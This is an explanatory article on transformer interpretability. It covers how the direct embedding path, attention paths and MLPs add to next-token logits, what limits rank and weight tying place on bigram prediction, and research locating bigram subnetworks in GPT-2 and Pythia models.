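# How transformers combine the direct embedding path with attention

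## What are the direct path and the attention paths?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a text and gives every possible next word a score. Each score is a sum of contributions. Some depend only on the last word of the text so far. Others depend on earlier words, whose information reaches the last position through attention, the mechanism that carries information between positions in a text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study a network's weights and internal activity to try to work out how it computes its outputs, separate these contributions by following each route from an input word to the scores and writing down what it adds. The direct path runs from the last word to the scores without passing through any layer of the network. An attention path passes through at least one attention head, the unit that performs attention.

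In the text "Barack Smith spoke first. Later, Barack", the last word alone makes "Obama" a likely next word, since "Obama" so often follows "Barack" in English, but the context makes "Smith" likely. A transformer has paths for both kinds of evidence, and they all add to the same list of scores, so the prediction depends on how much each path adds to the scores for "Obama" and "Smith".

### From text to scores

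Models process text as tokens, which come from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A token can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A less common name such as "Ralph" is often one token when a space comes before it and two ("R" and "alph") otherwise, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which introduced most of the terms used here. For simplicity, we assume that each word in the Barack text is one token and that both occurrences of "Barack" are the same token.

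The column vector $x_i$ represents the token at position $i$, with a one in the slot for that token and zeros everywhere else. The embedding matrix $W_E$ has one column for each token in the vocabulary, so the product $W_E x_i$ is the column for that token. This column is the token's embedding, a vector of fixed length $d$.

The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps at each position. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back. The stream at any depth is therefore the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far, and a later layer can remove an earlier layer's output only by adding its negative. Because outputs only add, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the model as a graph in which any component's output can influence any later component, including those several layers away.

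A standard layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron). *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes MLPs as processing information within a position and attention layers as moving it between positions.

An attention head does its part in four steps. Let $r_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$.

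1. The head multiplies $r_i$ by three learned matrices, which gives a query $W_Q r_i$, a key $W_K r_i$ and a value $W_V r_i$ at every position.
2. To update position $n$, it takes the dot product of the query at $n$ with the key at each position $j$ up to and including $n$, and divides by a constant. Later positions play no part, since the model has to predict them.
3. A softmax turns these dot products into attention weights $A_{n,j}$. It exponentiates each one and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and add up to one.
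4. The head averages the value vectors with these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $n$.

Together, the third and fourth steps add the vector $\sum_{j \le n} A_{n,j} W_O W_V r_j$ to the stream. The value and output matrices always appear as a product, so we write $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. The head thus has two separable parts. The QK circuit, made from the query and key matrices, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what the head writes to the stream when it attends there.

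A layer usually has several heads, and their combined output can be written as a sum with one term per head. This is hard to see in the original description of the transformer, where the heads' results are stacked and multiplied by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that splitting this matrix into one block per head, running each head alone, and adding the results gives exactly the same output, so each head's contribution can be described separately.

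The MLP acts on each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream at that position by a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, applies a nonlinear function $g$ to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), multiplies by a second matrix $W_{\text{out}}$, and adds the result back to the stream.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final residual stream at position $n$ by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives the logits, one score for each candidate next token. Another softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between logits. For example, "Smith" is more probable than "Obama" exactly when its logit is higher. Most models also rescale the residual stream before each layer and before the unembedding. This step,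 called layer normalisation, makes the sizes of different paths harder to compare, and the algebra of paths usually leaves it out.

### The paths of a one-layer model

The cleanest case is a model with a single layer of attention and no MLP. At the last position $n$, the residual stream after that layer is the embedding of the current token plus what each head $h$ has added:

$$r_n = W_E x_n + \sum_h \sum_{j \le n} A^h_{n,j}\, W^h_{OV} W_E x_j .$$

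The logits $\ell_n$ are $W_U r_n$. Multiplying through by $W_U$ gives

$$\ell_n = \underbrace{W_U W_E x_n}_{\text{direct path}} \;+\; \sum_h \underbrace{\sum_{j \le n} A^h_{n,j}\, W_U W^h_{OV} W_E x_j}_{\text{attention paths through head } h} .$$

Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion. It turns the model from a product with one factor for each stage of the computation into a sum with one term for each end-to-end route. The expansion is exact except for omitting layer normalisation and the constant bias terms that some models include.

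The product $W_U W_E$ is a square table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The limited length of the embedding vectors restricts which tables the product can form. In the Barack text, $x_n$ is "Barack", so the direct path uses the "Barack" column. The entry in the "Obama" row is the amount that the direct path adds to the logit of "Obama". The direct path uses the same column for every text that ends in "Barack".

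Each head has a table of the same shape, $W_U W^h_{OV} W_E$. Each column corresponds to a source token, which the head attends to, and each row again corresponds to a candidate next token. The head multiplies each source token's column by the attention weight on that token and adds the results to the logits. If the table has a large entry in the "Smith" column and "Smith" row, attending to the "Smith" in the second position therefore raises the score of "Smith" as the next token.

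The sum over $j$ includes $n$ itself, because a head can attend to its own position. This route starts from the current token, as the direct path does, but it counts as an attention path because the size of its contribution changes with the context. Attention weights add up to one, so the weight left for the current token depends on how well the earlier tokens match the query.

Papers describe the direct path in different ways, which can hide that they mean the same term. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write tokens as rows, so their matrices appear in the opposite order, with the embedding on the left. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) calls the direct path the skip connection around the attention head. The direct path itself also differs slightly between models. Some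 models add a position vector to the token embedding, including the one-layer models in *Compact Proofs* and those in Adhikari's *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025). The position vector then also travels straight to the unembedding and adds to the logits an amount that depends on the token's position but not its identity. The models of Elhage and colleagues supply position only to the queries and keys, which keeps it out of the direct path.

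### Holding the attention weights fixed

Each term in the expansion is a matrix times $x_j$, but the expansion is not linear in the tokens because the weights $A^h_{n,j}$ also depend on them. In the one-layer model, the weight on position $j$ comes from the dot product of a query made from $x_n$ and a key made from $x_j$, which the softmax normalizes against the dot products for all the other positions. If "Jones" replaces "Smith", the head adds a different column. It may also attend to the second position more or less than before, which changes the share of attention left for every other token.

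Elhage and colleagues separate the two effects with a thought experiment. They run the model once and record every attention weight, then run it again with the recorded weights instead of computing new ones. In the second run each $A^h_{n,j}$ is a constant, so each token contributes a constant times a fixed matrix times its own vector $x_j$, and the logits are the sum of these contributions. The effect of one token no longer depends on the other tokens. If "Jones" replaces "Smith" in the second position while the weights are frozen, each head's contribution to the logits changes by its recorded weight on that position times the "Jones" column of its table minus the "Smith" column, and the total change is the sum over the heads.

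Freezing the attention patterns gives a complete account of what each token added, given where the heads attended, but doesn't explain why they attended there. If a model gets the Barack text right because one head attends strongly to "Smith", the frozen expansion attributes the result to "Smith", but explaining why the head attended to "Smith" requires looking at the QK circuit.

### Two layers, four paths

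Now let the model have two attention layers with one head in each, and still no MLP. Between input and output a route meets two heads, and it can go through each of them or pass it by along the residual stream. That makes four routes:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\ell_n ={}& W_U W_E x_n \\
&+ \sum_{j} A^1_{n,j}\, W_U W^1_{OV} W_E x_j \\
&+ \sum_{j} A^2_{n,j}\, W_U W^2_{OV} W_E x_j \\
&+ \sum_{j}\sum_{i} A^2_{n,j} A^1_{j,i}\, W_U W^2_{OV} W^1_{OV} W_E x_i .
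\end{aligned}
$$

The top line is the direct path, unchanged from the one-layer model. The next two lines are paths through a single head, the first in layer one and the second in layer two. In the bottom line, the first-layer head moves information from position $i$ to position $j$, and the second-layer head moves it from $j$ to $n$. In the Barack text, the first-layer head could move information from the opening "Barack" to the position of "Smith", and the second-layer head could move it from there to the final "Barack". Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head, since it behaves like one head with its own attention weights (the product of the two sets) and its own OV matrix (the product of the two matrices).

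The first layer's output also enters the second layer's queries and keys, so it helps determine $A^2$. This influence has no separate term in the sum because it acts through the attention weights, and freezing those weights hides it. Many multi-step procedures depend on this form of composition.

Each additional layer with one head doubles the number of paths, because every existing path can now go through the new head or around it. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) state in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* that $L$ blocks give $2^L$ paths when all the blocks are linear. The number grows faster with more heads per layer.

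Ferrando and colleagues split the same logits more coarsely, into one term for the embedding and one for each head and each MLP, all multiplied by $W_U$. The number of terms then grows only linearly with the number of components. The two-layer model has three terms instead of four, because the second-layer head's output counts as one term, which includes both the information it took from the original embeddings and the information that the first-layer head had already moved. "The contribution of a head" may therefore refer to this whole output or to a single path through the head. The direct path is the same under both methods, since $W_U W_E x_n$ is a separate term in each.

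### What an MLP does to the expansion

Put an MLP after the attention layer of the one-layer model. It reads the sum of two vectors, the embedding of the current token, $e_n = W_E x_n$, and the combined output of the heads, which we can call $a_n$. The logits gain a third term:

$$\ell_n = W_U e_n + W_U a_n + W_U W_{\text{out}}\, g\big(W_{\text{in}}(e_n + a_n)\big) .$$

The first two terms are the direct path and the attention paths from before, and they remain exact. The last term generally doesn't split into a part from $e_n$ and a part from $a_n$, because $g$ is nonlinear in real models. It keeps some inputs near zero and lets others through, so $g$ of a sum generally differs from the sum of two $g$'s. If $g$ were linear, the term would split and the path expansion would continue as before.

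A neuron might activate only when its input passes a threshold. The embedding of "Barack" and the information about "Smith" that an attention head has brought in might each contribute too little to reach that threshold alone, but together they could pass it. The neuron's output would then depend on both, and algebra would not determine how much of it to attribute to each.

Only $g$ prevents the MLP from being split into separate paths. Elhage and colleagues note that the input to each neuron, before $g$ acts on it, expands into one path from the current token and one through each head from the tokens that head attended to. After $g$, in the final MLP of a network, the product $W_U W_{\text{out}}$ gives the effect of each neuron on each logit.

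Chen and colleagues write the troublesome term in general form as $\gamma_2(\eta + \gamma_1(\eta))$. In this case, $\eta$ is the embedding, $\gamma_1$ is the attention layer and $\gamma_2$ is the MLP. They approximate $\gamma_2$ with two truncated Taylor series, one near $\eta$ and one near $\gamma_1(\eta)$, and combine them using weights that add up to one. They keep the approximation error as a remainder, so the total is still exact. However, the remainder doesn't necessarily shrink as the series gets longer. The analyst also has to choose the weights, either by fixing them in advance or by tuning them to make the remainder small, so two people could split the same MLP output differently and both recover the correct logits.

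### Direct paths and bigram paths

A bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens, and a bigram prediction is a prediction of the next token that depends only on the current one. The direct path can make only bigram predictions, but MLPs can make them too. An MLP works on one position at a time, so if it receives the embedding of "Barack" and nothing from any head, its output depends on "Barack" alone. It can then raise the score of "Obama", just as $W_U W_E$ can.

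Chen and colleagues define a bigram path as any route from the current token to the logits that avoids attention. They include the direct path, which runs straight from embedding to unembedding. In the language model OLMo-7B, they found another bigram path that passes through one of the MLPs and promotes the suffix "-ing" after the current token.

| Route to the logits | Which tokens can affect it | Direct path | Bigram path | Attention path |
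|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding, unembedding | Current token only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Embedding, MLP, unembedding | Current token only | No | Yes | No |
| Embedding, head, unembedding | Current and earlier tokens | No | No | Yes |
| Embedding, head, MLP, unembedding | Current and earlier tokens | No | No | Yes |

The two routes that include an MLP are less clear-cut than they look in the table. When the MLP reads the embedding and the head outputs together, we have to choose how to isolate its bigram part, which we don't have to do for the direct path. For instance, we could take what the MLP would have written if it had received only the embedding.

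In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched GPT-2 and Pythia models for small sets of weights that suffice for bigram predictions, and found those weights concentrated in the first MLP. When they kept only the direct path, consisting of the embedding and unembedding matrices and layer normalisation, the predictions did not follow bigram statistics closely. *Context Staircase* (2026) splits the training signal for each token's embedding into direct, attention and feed-forward parts, and derives that the direct part depends on which tokens tend to follow that token. According to the same analysis, the feed-forward part also carries this information early in training.

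If a model predicts "Obama" when given only "Barack", its bigram paths favour "Obama". But we can't tell from the prediction alone whether that preference comes from $W_U W_E$ or from an MLP.

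## What can the direct path predict on its own?

Removing every layer from a transformer leaves only the direct path. Elhage and colleagues call the result a zero-layer transformer. Its logits are $W_U W_E x_n$, so it can learn at most how often one token follows another.

### The best table for next-token loss

Let $T = W_U W_E$, and let $T_{b,a}$ be the logit of candidate $b$ when the current token is $a$. In the training text, $a$ makes up a share $p(a)$ of the tokens, and $b$ comes next in a share $p(b \mid a)$ of those cases. The model's own probability for $b$ is

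$$q(b \mid a) = \frac{e^{T_{b,a}}}{\sum_c e^{T_{c,a}}} ,$$

and the next-token loss is the average negative log-probability of the tokens that actually come next:

$$L = -\sum_a p(a) \sum_b p(b \mid a)\, \log q(b \mid a) .$$

Suppose for now that training can set every entry of $T$ independently. Column $a$ then affects only the inner sum for $a$, which is smallest when $q(b \mid a) = p(b \mid a)$ for every $b$. Taking logs gives

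$$T_{b,a} = \log p(b \mid a) + c_a ,$$

where $c_a$ can be any constant, since adding the same amount to a whole column leaves the probabilities unchanged. This is why Elhage and colleagues say that the best zero-layer model approximates the bigram log-likelihood.

If "Obama" follows "Barack" in 90 of every 100 cases and "Smith" follows it in one, the logit of "Obama" after "Barack" should exceed that of "Smith" by $\log 90$, or about 4.5. The model then makes "Obama" 90 times as likely as "Smith" whenever the text ends in "Barack", even if the text has already introduced someone named Barack Smith. No finite table is exactly optimal for pairs that never occur in the training text, because the log of zero is minus infinity. Lowering the entries for these pairs always reduces the loss slightly further.

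### The parallel with word embeddings

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, had already found a similar table inside an older method, skip-gram with negative sampling, which the word2vec software uses to train word vectors. The method learns one vector $w$ for each word and another vector $c$ for each context word, meaning a word that appears within a few places of the first. Training raises the dot product $w \cdot c$ for pairs that occur in the text and lowers it for $k$ randomly drawn pairs per real one. Levy and Goldberg treated each dot product as a free variable, set the derivative of the objective to zero, and obtained

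$$w \cdot c = \log \frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)} - \log k .$$

The first term is the pointwise mutual information of the two words. It measures how much more often they occur together than expected from their separate frequencies.

If the only context is the next token, the pointwise mutual information of $a$ and $b$ equals $\log p(b \mid a) - \log p(b)$, so the skip-gram table leaves out how common $b$ is overall. A zero-layer transformer must account for this, because common tokens need a high probability after many different tokens. Noise-contrastive estimation, which Levy and Goldberg also analyse, is closer to the zero-layer transformer. Its optimal entries are $\log P(w \mid c) - \log k$, which is the zero-layer solution when $c$ is the current token, with the same constant subtracted in every column. People who work with word vectors usually keep the word matrix and ignore the context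 matrix, whereas a transformer needs both to compute a logit.

### Squeezing the table through the model width

Both derivations assume that every entry of the table can vary independently. *InfiniteWalk* (2020) describes Levy and Goldberg's proof as requiring vectors at least as long as the vocabulary, but practical language models use much shorter ones. GPT-2 small (2019) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and vectors of length 768. Its direct-path table has $50{,}257^2$ entries, about 2.5 billion. The embedding matrix has $50{,}257 \times 768$, about 39 million, and a separate unembedding matrix would add the same number.

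The product of the two matrices has rank at most 768 because every column is a weighted sum of the same 768 columns of $W_U$, and only the weights change with the current token. So after any token, the logits of 768 suitably chosen candidates determine the logits of the other 49,489. The free constants $c_a$ help very little, since they can account for only one more dimension of the log-probability table.

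When the table doesn't fit within the rank limit, some of its entries will be wrong. Levy and Goldberg show that skip-gram training penalises errors on frequent pairs more than errors on rare ones. The same holds for the zero-layer model, whose loss weights column $a$ by $p(a)$. In Levy and Goldberg's experiments on English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 189,533 words and $k = 1$, the trained vectors missed the optimal value of the objective by 31.4% at width 100, 29.4% at width 500 and 7.4% at width 1,000. These gaps may come partly from imperfect training rather than entirely from the rank limit.

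A low rank doesn't by itself limit the number of different predictions. Liu (2026), in *Bigram 1*, trained small transformers on walks around a circle of tokens. The context was a single token, so the one attention layer could attend only to that token and acted as a fixed matrix between the embedding and the unembedding. When the walk always moved one step to the right, a width of 2 was enough for perfect prediction. The model could do this by placing the embeddings around a circle and using the fixed matrix to rotate them by one step.

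When the walk could go either way, width 2 left the model about as uncertain as a choice among three tokens, though the best possible is a choice between two. Width 4 reached that optimum with vocabularies of 10, 100 and 1,000 tokens. A formula shows why the required width need not grow. Let $\delta$ be the angle between a candidate and the current token, let $\delta_0$ be the angle of one step, and give the candidate the score

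$$-\kappa\,(\cos\delta - \cos\delta_0)^2 .$$

When $\kappa$ is positive, the score is highest exactly one step to either side, and a large enough $\kappa$ gives those two tokens nearly all the probability. Expanding the square gives a constant, a multiple of $\cos\delta$ and a multiple of $\cos 2\delta$. Each cosine is a dot product of two-dimensional vectors, so the whole table needs only four dimensions.

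English bigrams are much less regular than steps around a circle, but an experiment by Chang and Bergen suggests that a large part of them fits within the rank limit. They inserted a learned square matrix $M$ between a trained model's embedding and unembedding. The resulting table, $W_U M W_E$, still has rank no higher than the model's width. They compared each token's surprisal, the negative log of its probability, under this table and under a true bigram model. The correlation was 0.921 for a retrained GPT-2 small and 0.936 for Pythia 1B, which has width 2,048, but only 0.615 for Pythia 160M, which has the same width as GPT-2 small. They fitted $M$ to the internal activations of a bigram subnetwork rather than directly to bigram frequencies, so a better $M$ may exist. Correlation also ignores differences in overall scale. Still, in two of the three models, the rank limit allows a much better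 bigram table than the direct path's own.

### Tied embeddings

Many models use weight tying, which sets $W_U = W_E^\top$ so that one matrix serves for both embedding and unembedding. This halves the number of embedding parameters, but it restricts the direct path much more than the width does. The table becomes $W_E^\top W_E$, and its entry for $B$ after $A$ is the dot product of the two embeddings, $s_{AB} = e_A \cdot e_B$. The entry for $A$ after $B$ is therefore the same.

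Take three tokens $A$, $B$ and $C$, and assume that the model has no layers and no final normalisation. The log-odds of one candidate over another, the log of the ratio of their probabilities, equals the difference between their logits. So we have

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{after } A,\ B \text{ over } C: &\quad s_{AB} - s_{AC} \\
\text{after } B,\ C \text{ over } A: &\quad s_{BC} - s_{AB} \\
\text{after } C,\ A \text{ over } B: &\quad s_{AC} - s_{BC}
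\end{aligned}
$$

Each dot product appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the three log-odds sum to zero. Predicting a text that endlessly repeats "red green blue" requires all three to be positive, which is impossible. With separate matrices, two dimensions are enough to predict the same text, using the rotation that solves the one-way walk.

An output bias doesn't help. It adds a fixed number $b_X$ to the logit of each candidate $X$, whatever the current token is. The three log-odds then gain $b_B - b_C$, $b_C - b_A$ and $b_A - b_B$, which also sum to zero. More generally, adding $b_A$ to every entry in the column for $A$ changes no probability, and it turns the entry for $B$ into $s_{AB} + b_A + b_B$, which is again symmetric in $A$ and $B$.

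If a tied zero-layer model generates a long text by sampling from its own predictions, the pair $AB$ appears with a frequency proportional to $e^{s_{AB} + b_A + b_B}$. Because $s_{AB} = s_{BA}$, the pair $BA$ appears equally often. For example, the model must write "Obama Barack" as often as "Barack Obama".

Repetition brings in a further restriction. The log-odds of $B$ over $A$ after $A$, plus the log-odds of $A$ over $B$ after $B$, come to

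$$2 s_{AB} - s_{AA} - s_{BB} = -\lVert e_A - e_B \rVert^2 ,$$

which is never positive. Two tokens therefore can't each make the other more likely than a repetition of itself. For a vocabulary of only "red", "green" and "blue", the best that the tied path can do on the repeating text is to give each word a probability of one third. The loss is convex in the table, so averaging a solution over the three rotations of the words can't make it worse. The averaged table has one value along the diagonal and another value, no larger, everywhere else, so the correct word gets at most a third.

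Liu also used tied matrices, and remarked that without the attention layer's matrix each token could map only to itself, making the walk impossible. The walk would indeed be impossible, since each point on the circle has to make its neighbours more likely than itself. But the stated reason is slightly too strong, because a token can map to a different one. With embeddings $(1, 0)$ for $A$ and $(2, 0)$ for $B$, the most likely next token is $B$ after either $A$ or $B$.

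The final normalisation in real models weakens the result. If it only divides the embedding of the current token by a positive number, the three log-odds no longer sum exactly to zero, but they keep their signs, so the cycle remains impossible. GPT-2's layer normalisation also applies a learned gain to each coordinate and adds a learned vector, which acts like an output bias. Rescaling and a bias together can break the proof, so the proof doesn't strictly rule out a cycle in GPT-2's direct path. Any layer can also supply what the symmetric table lacks, as the attention layer did in Liu's models.

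### Tying in current models

*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish et al., 2026) lists GPT-2 and Gemma among the models that tie their embedding and unembedding matrices, and Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 among those that don't. Qwen3 ties them in models of up to 4 billion parameters and keeps them separate in models of 8 billion or more. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) adds Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 to the models that tie them. Size explains much of the pattern, because a large model saves relatively little by sharing the two matrices. They hold 73.4% of all parameters in Pythia 70M, which doesn't tie them, but only 9.2% in Pythia 2.8B.

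A shared matrix has to both represent input tokens and distinguish between output tokens. Lopardo and colleagues compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B to test which role influences the matrix more. After they fitted the best linear map between matrices, the tied matrix was more similar to the untied output matrix (mean cosine similarity 0.719) than to the untied input matrix (0.525). The two versions were trained on different editions of the same dataset, which may account for some of the difference.

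They trace the bias to the gradients, about 70% of which reached the shared matrix through the output side during the first 1,000 training steps. As expected, multiplying the input-side gradients by five made the shared matrix less similar to the untied output matrix, but only slightly (from 0.384 to 0.369). Each setting was trained only once, so this is weak evidence for the size of the effect.

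In a tied model, each entry in the direct-path table is the cosine similarity between two token embeddings, multiplied by the lengths of both vectors. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, measured these similarities in dozens of open models. The most similar pairs included variants of one word, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats", and to a lesser degree related words, such as "cat" and "dog". In a tied model with this arrangement, the direct path raises the logits of "Cat" and "cats" after "cat", although they seldom follow it. The path also adds the squared length of the current token's embedding to that token's logit, which favours repeating it. Other paths have to outweigh both effects.

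Using separate embedding and unembedding matrices removes this built-in push toward repeating the current token. Lopardo and colleagues measured the cosine between each token's input vector and its own output vector in two untied models and found a mean of 0.012 in OLMo-1B and −0.001 in Pythia 2.8B. On average, the direct path in these models therefore does little to make a token follow itself, though a mean near zero could hide large positive and negative effects. An unembedding matrix that inverted the embedding would only predict the current token again. Consistent with these results, Elhage and colleagues warn that the unembedding matrix, despite its name, should not be expected to do this.

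### The bigrams that other paths leave over

In a model with layers, the direct path is one term among many, and training adjusts it in the presence of the others. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to $T_{b,a}$ to zero gives a simple condition. Averaged over all the texts that end in $a$, the model's probability for $b$ must equal $p(b \mid a)$. This is a condition on the whole model, so the direct path has to supply only what the other paths do not. Suppose that the right log-odds of "Obama" over "Smith" after "Barack" is 4.5, and that an MLP already contributes 3 in every context. If no other path contributes, the direct path should then add 1.5. (The rank limit means that a real model can meet the condition only approximately, because it can't adjust each entry alone.)

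Elhage and colleagues describe $W_U W_E$ in larger models as holding a kind of residual of the bigram statistics. They say it often seems to help with pairs that no general grammatical rule covers, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". It is plausible that MLPs would handle the general rules and leave specific pairs to the direct path, because an MLP can apply a rule about which kinds of word follow "the" to thousands of pairs through a few shared features, whereas a first name and a surname make a single pair. But a model could also move some of the score for "Obama" from the direct path to an MLP without changing any prediction or the loss, so what the direct path holds depends on how training went.

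Chang and Bergen found these correlations with bigram surprisal:

| Model | Direct path alone | With a learned matrix in between | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.305 | 0.615 | 0.690 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.628 | 0.936 | 0.632 |
| GPT-2 small, retrained | 0.680 | 0.921 | 0.680 |

The left-over account predicts the low figures in the first column, since a residual need not resemble the whole bigram table. But the figures don't confirm that account, because they could also arise if training had shaped the embeddings mainly as inputs to the layers and much less for what they add directly to the logits. There is some evidence for this explanation too. Elhage and colleagues analysed the main directions of the embedding and unembedding matrices together, and found some that both matrices use and others that only one uses. Whatever an embedding holds in a direction that the unembedding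 doesn't use adds nothing to the direct path, but the layers can still read it.

The second column shows that the embeddings of the two larger models carry enough information to predict bigrams well once a suitable matrix aligns them with the unembedding. Chang and Bergen caution that a learned matrix can extract predictions that the model itself never makes at that point. In the trained models, the layers, chiefly the first MLP, do most of this alignment. A sharper test of the left-over account would compare $W_U W_E$ with the part of the bigram table that those layers get wrong.

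## Where do trained language models keep their current-token predictions?

The direct path of a trained model is a poor bigram table, so if the model can make good bigram predictions, its layers must help make them. Chang and Bergen looked for the smallest part of the layers that is enough for good bigram predictions.

A bigram subnetwork is a set of weights that makes the model imitate the bigram probabilities $p(b \mid a)$ when every other weight in the layers is zero. The embedding matrix, the unembedding matrix and the layer normalisation keep their trained values. A layer whose weights are all zero adds nothing to the residual stream, so the empty subnetwork is the direct path. Searching for a bigram subnetwork therefore shows what must be added to the direct path to get a good bigram table.

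### Searching for the subnetwork

Pythia 1B has about 805 million weights in its layers, too many to try every subset, so Chang and Bergen used continuous sparsification, which replaces the keep-or-drop choice for each weight with a number that gradient descent can adjust.

1. Freeze the trained weights and give each one a new parameter $m_i$, which starts at zero.
2. Multiply each weight by a mask value $M_i = \sigma(m_i/\tau)$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between zero and one, so every mask value starts at one half.
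3. Train only the $m_i$, using English web text.
4. Divide the temperature $\tau$ by 1.001 at each step. After 5,000 steps the sigmoid is about 150 times as steep, which pushes the mask values towards zero or one.
5. Stop when almost no values remain in between, and round them.

The training loss for a text $x$ is

$$\text{CrossEntropy}\big(P(x),\, \text{MaskedModel}_M(x)\big) + \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i M_i}{|M|} .$$

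The first term compares the masked model's predictions with the bigram distribution $P(x)$. The second is the average mask value, so $\lambda$ sets the penalty for keeping a weight. When $\lambda$ was zero, most searches kept about half of the weights, because keeping or dropping most of them made little difference to the predictions. Larger values of $\lambda$ gave much smaller subnetworks.

The best subnetwork in each of the eight models correlates with bigram surprisal at more than 0.95:

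| Model | Full model | Best bigram subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.624 | 0.979 |
| GPT-2 small, retrained | 0.680 | 0.987 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.582 | 0.985 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.583 | 0.986 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.737 | 0.961 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.690 | 0.964 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.650 | 0.983 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.632 | 0.987 |

The correlation stops improving at roughly 10 million active weights, regardless of model size. Much smaller subnetworks do nearly as well. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork of 1.38 million weights, or 0.17% of those outside the embeddings, reaches a correlation of 0.959. For their closer analyses, Chang and Bergen used the sparsest subnetwork whose correlation was within 0.04 of that of the subnetwork they found at $\lambda = 0$. In GPT-2 large, this subnetwork had 0.10% of the weights and a correlation of 0.946.

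These small sets of weights don't hold the bigram table by themselves. The mask doesn't change the embedding and unembedding matrices, which contain another 200 million or so parameters in Pythia 1B.

The subnetworks also generate text like bigram models. Given the opening "This is a sentence that", the Pythia 1B subnetwork continued with "the most of the most popular in the first time". Each word plausibly follows the one before it, but the whole phrase makes no sense.

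### The first MLP and the turn towards the next token

The first MLP holds more of the subnetwork than any other component. In the final version of Pythia 1B, 82.1% of the subnetwork's weights are in MLPs and 17.9% are in attention layers (11.6% in value and output matrices and 6.3% in query and key matrices).

A bigram subnetwork can use its attention weights to process the current token, because a head that attends to its own position can transform that token's vector, much as an MLP can. The query and key weights could help the head attend to its own position. If they were all zero, every dot product would be zero and the head would spread its attention evenly over the text, mixing in earlier tokens. Chang and Bergen also suggest that the attention weights may be needed to fit the subnetwork to the model's general patterns of activation.

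Bigram subnetworks exist throughout training. In Pythia 1B, they matched the bigram distribution most closely at around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions did. They then became less compact. Chang and Bergen estimate that 500,000 weights could reach a correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000 but only 0.919 at step 143,000, the end of training. Over the same period, the subnetworks spread into other layers, including attention layers. Chang and Bergen suggest this may be because training reuses some of the same weights for more nuanced predictions.

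The first layer also stands out in a separate measurement on the full models, with no mask. Chang and Bergen recorded the residual stream after each layer for 128,000 tokens. For each layer, they fitted one linear map from its activations back to the token embeddings and another forward to the final vectors that the model multiplies by $W_U$. They measured how far each map rotates the activations, apart from any stretching, by taking the median rotation angle over its complex eigenvalues. An eigenvalue $a + bi$ corresponds to a rotation by the angle whose tangent is $b/a$.

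In GPT-2 large, the median rotation needed to reach the final vectors fell from 70.5 degrees at the embeddings to 46.3 degrees after the first layer, a reduction of about a third. The rotation needed to get back to the embeddings rose from 0 to 56.2 degrees. So the first layer moves the activations away from representing the current token and towards the form that the model decodes into its prediction.

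The bigram subnetworks turn the activations similarly. In the Pythia 160M subnetwork, the first layer reduced the angle to the output from 68.5 to 34.5 degrees. Random subnetworks with the same number of weights in each part of the model turned the activations much less. The match was weaker in Pythia 1B, where the subnetwork turned the activations less than the full model did.

The mask training rewarded the subnetwork for converting embeddings into next-token predictions, so some turn of this kind was expected. The full-model figures are therefore stronger evidence that the first layer makes this turn in normal use. But they cover the layer's attention and MLP together, so they don't show how much of the turn comes from the MLP.

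A turn towards the output also doesn't amount to a bigram prediction. We could check for one by multiplying the residual stream after the first layer by $W_U$, a method called the logit lens, but it is unreliable in early layers. The tuned lens inserts a learned linear map before $W_U$, but such a map can get good bigram predictions even from the raw embeddings, so finding them after the first layer would prove little. For this reason, Chang and Bergen don't claim that the full model makes a bigram prediction early on and then revises it.

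### Removing the subnetwork

If the full model relies on these weights, setting them to zero should damage its predictions. When Chang and Bergen did this, the next-token loss on 1.2 million held-out tokens rose steeply. With a thousandth of its layer weights zeroed, GPT-2 large produced one line break after another. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen weights in each part of the model had almost no effect.

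They also compared bigram subnetworks with what they call optimal subnetworks, whose masks they trained in the same way but with the model's own predictions as the target instead of the bigram distribution. Removing a bigram subnetwork damaged the model about as much as removing an optimal one, and sometimes more, although the optimal subnetworks were slightly larger.

The random control rules out the number of weights and their layer as explanations for the rise in loss, but it doesn't show that the loss rises because bigram predictions disappear. Any method that picks out influential weights would pass the same test, and first-layer weights can influence everything later layers compute.

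Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) describe another use of the first MLP in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code, with most weights fixed at zero to make the remaining connections easier to trace. To predict whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark, one of these models uses one neuron in its first MLP to mark the position of the opening quotation mark and another to record its type. A later attention head finds the marked position and copies the type to the end of the string.

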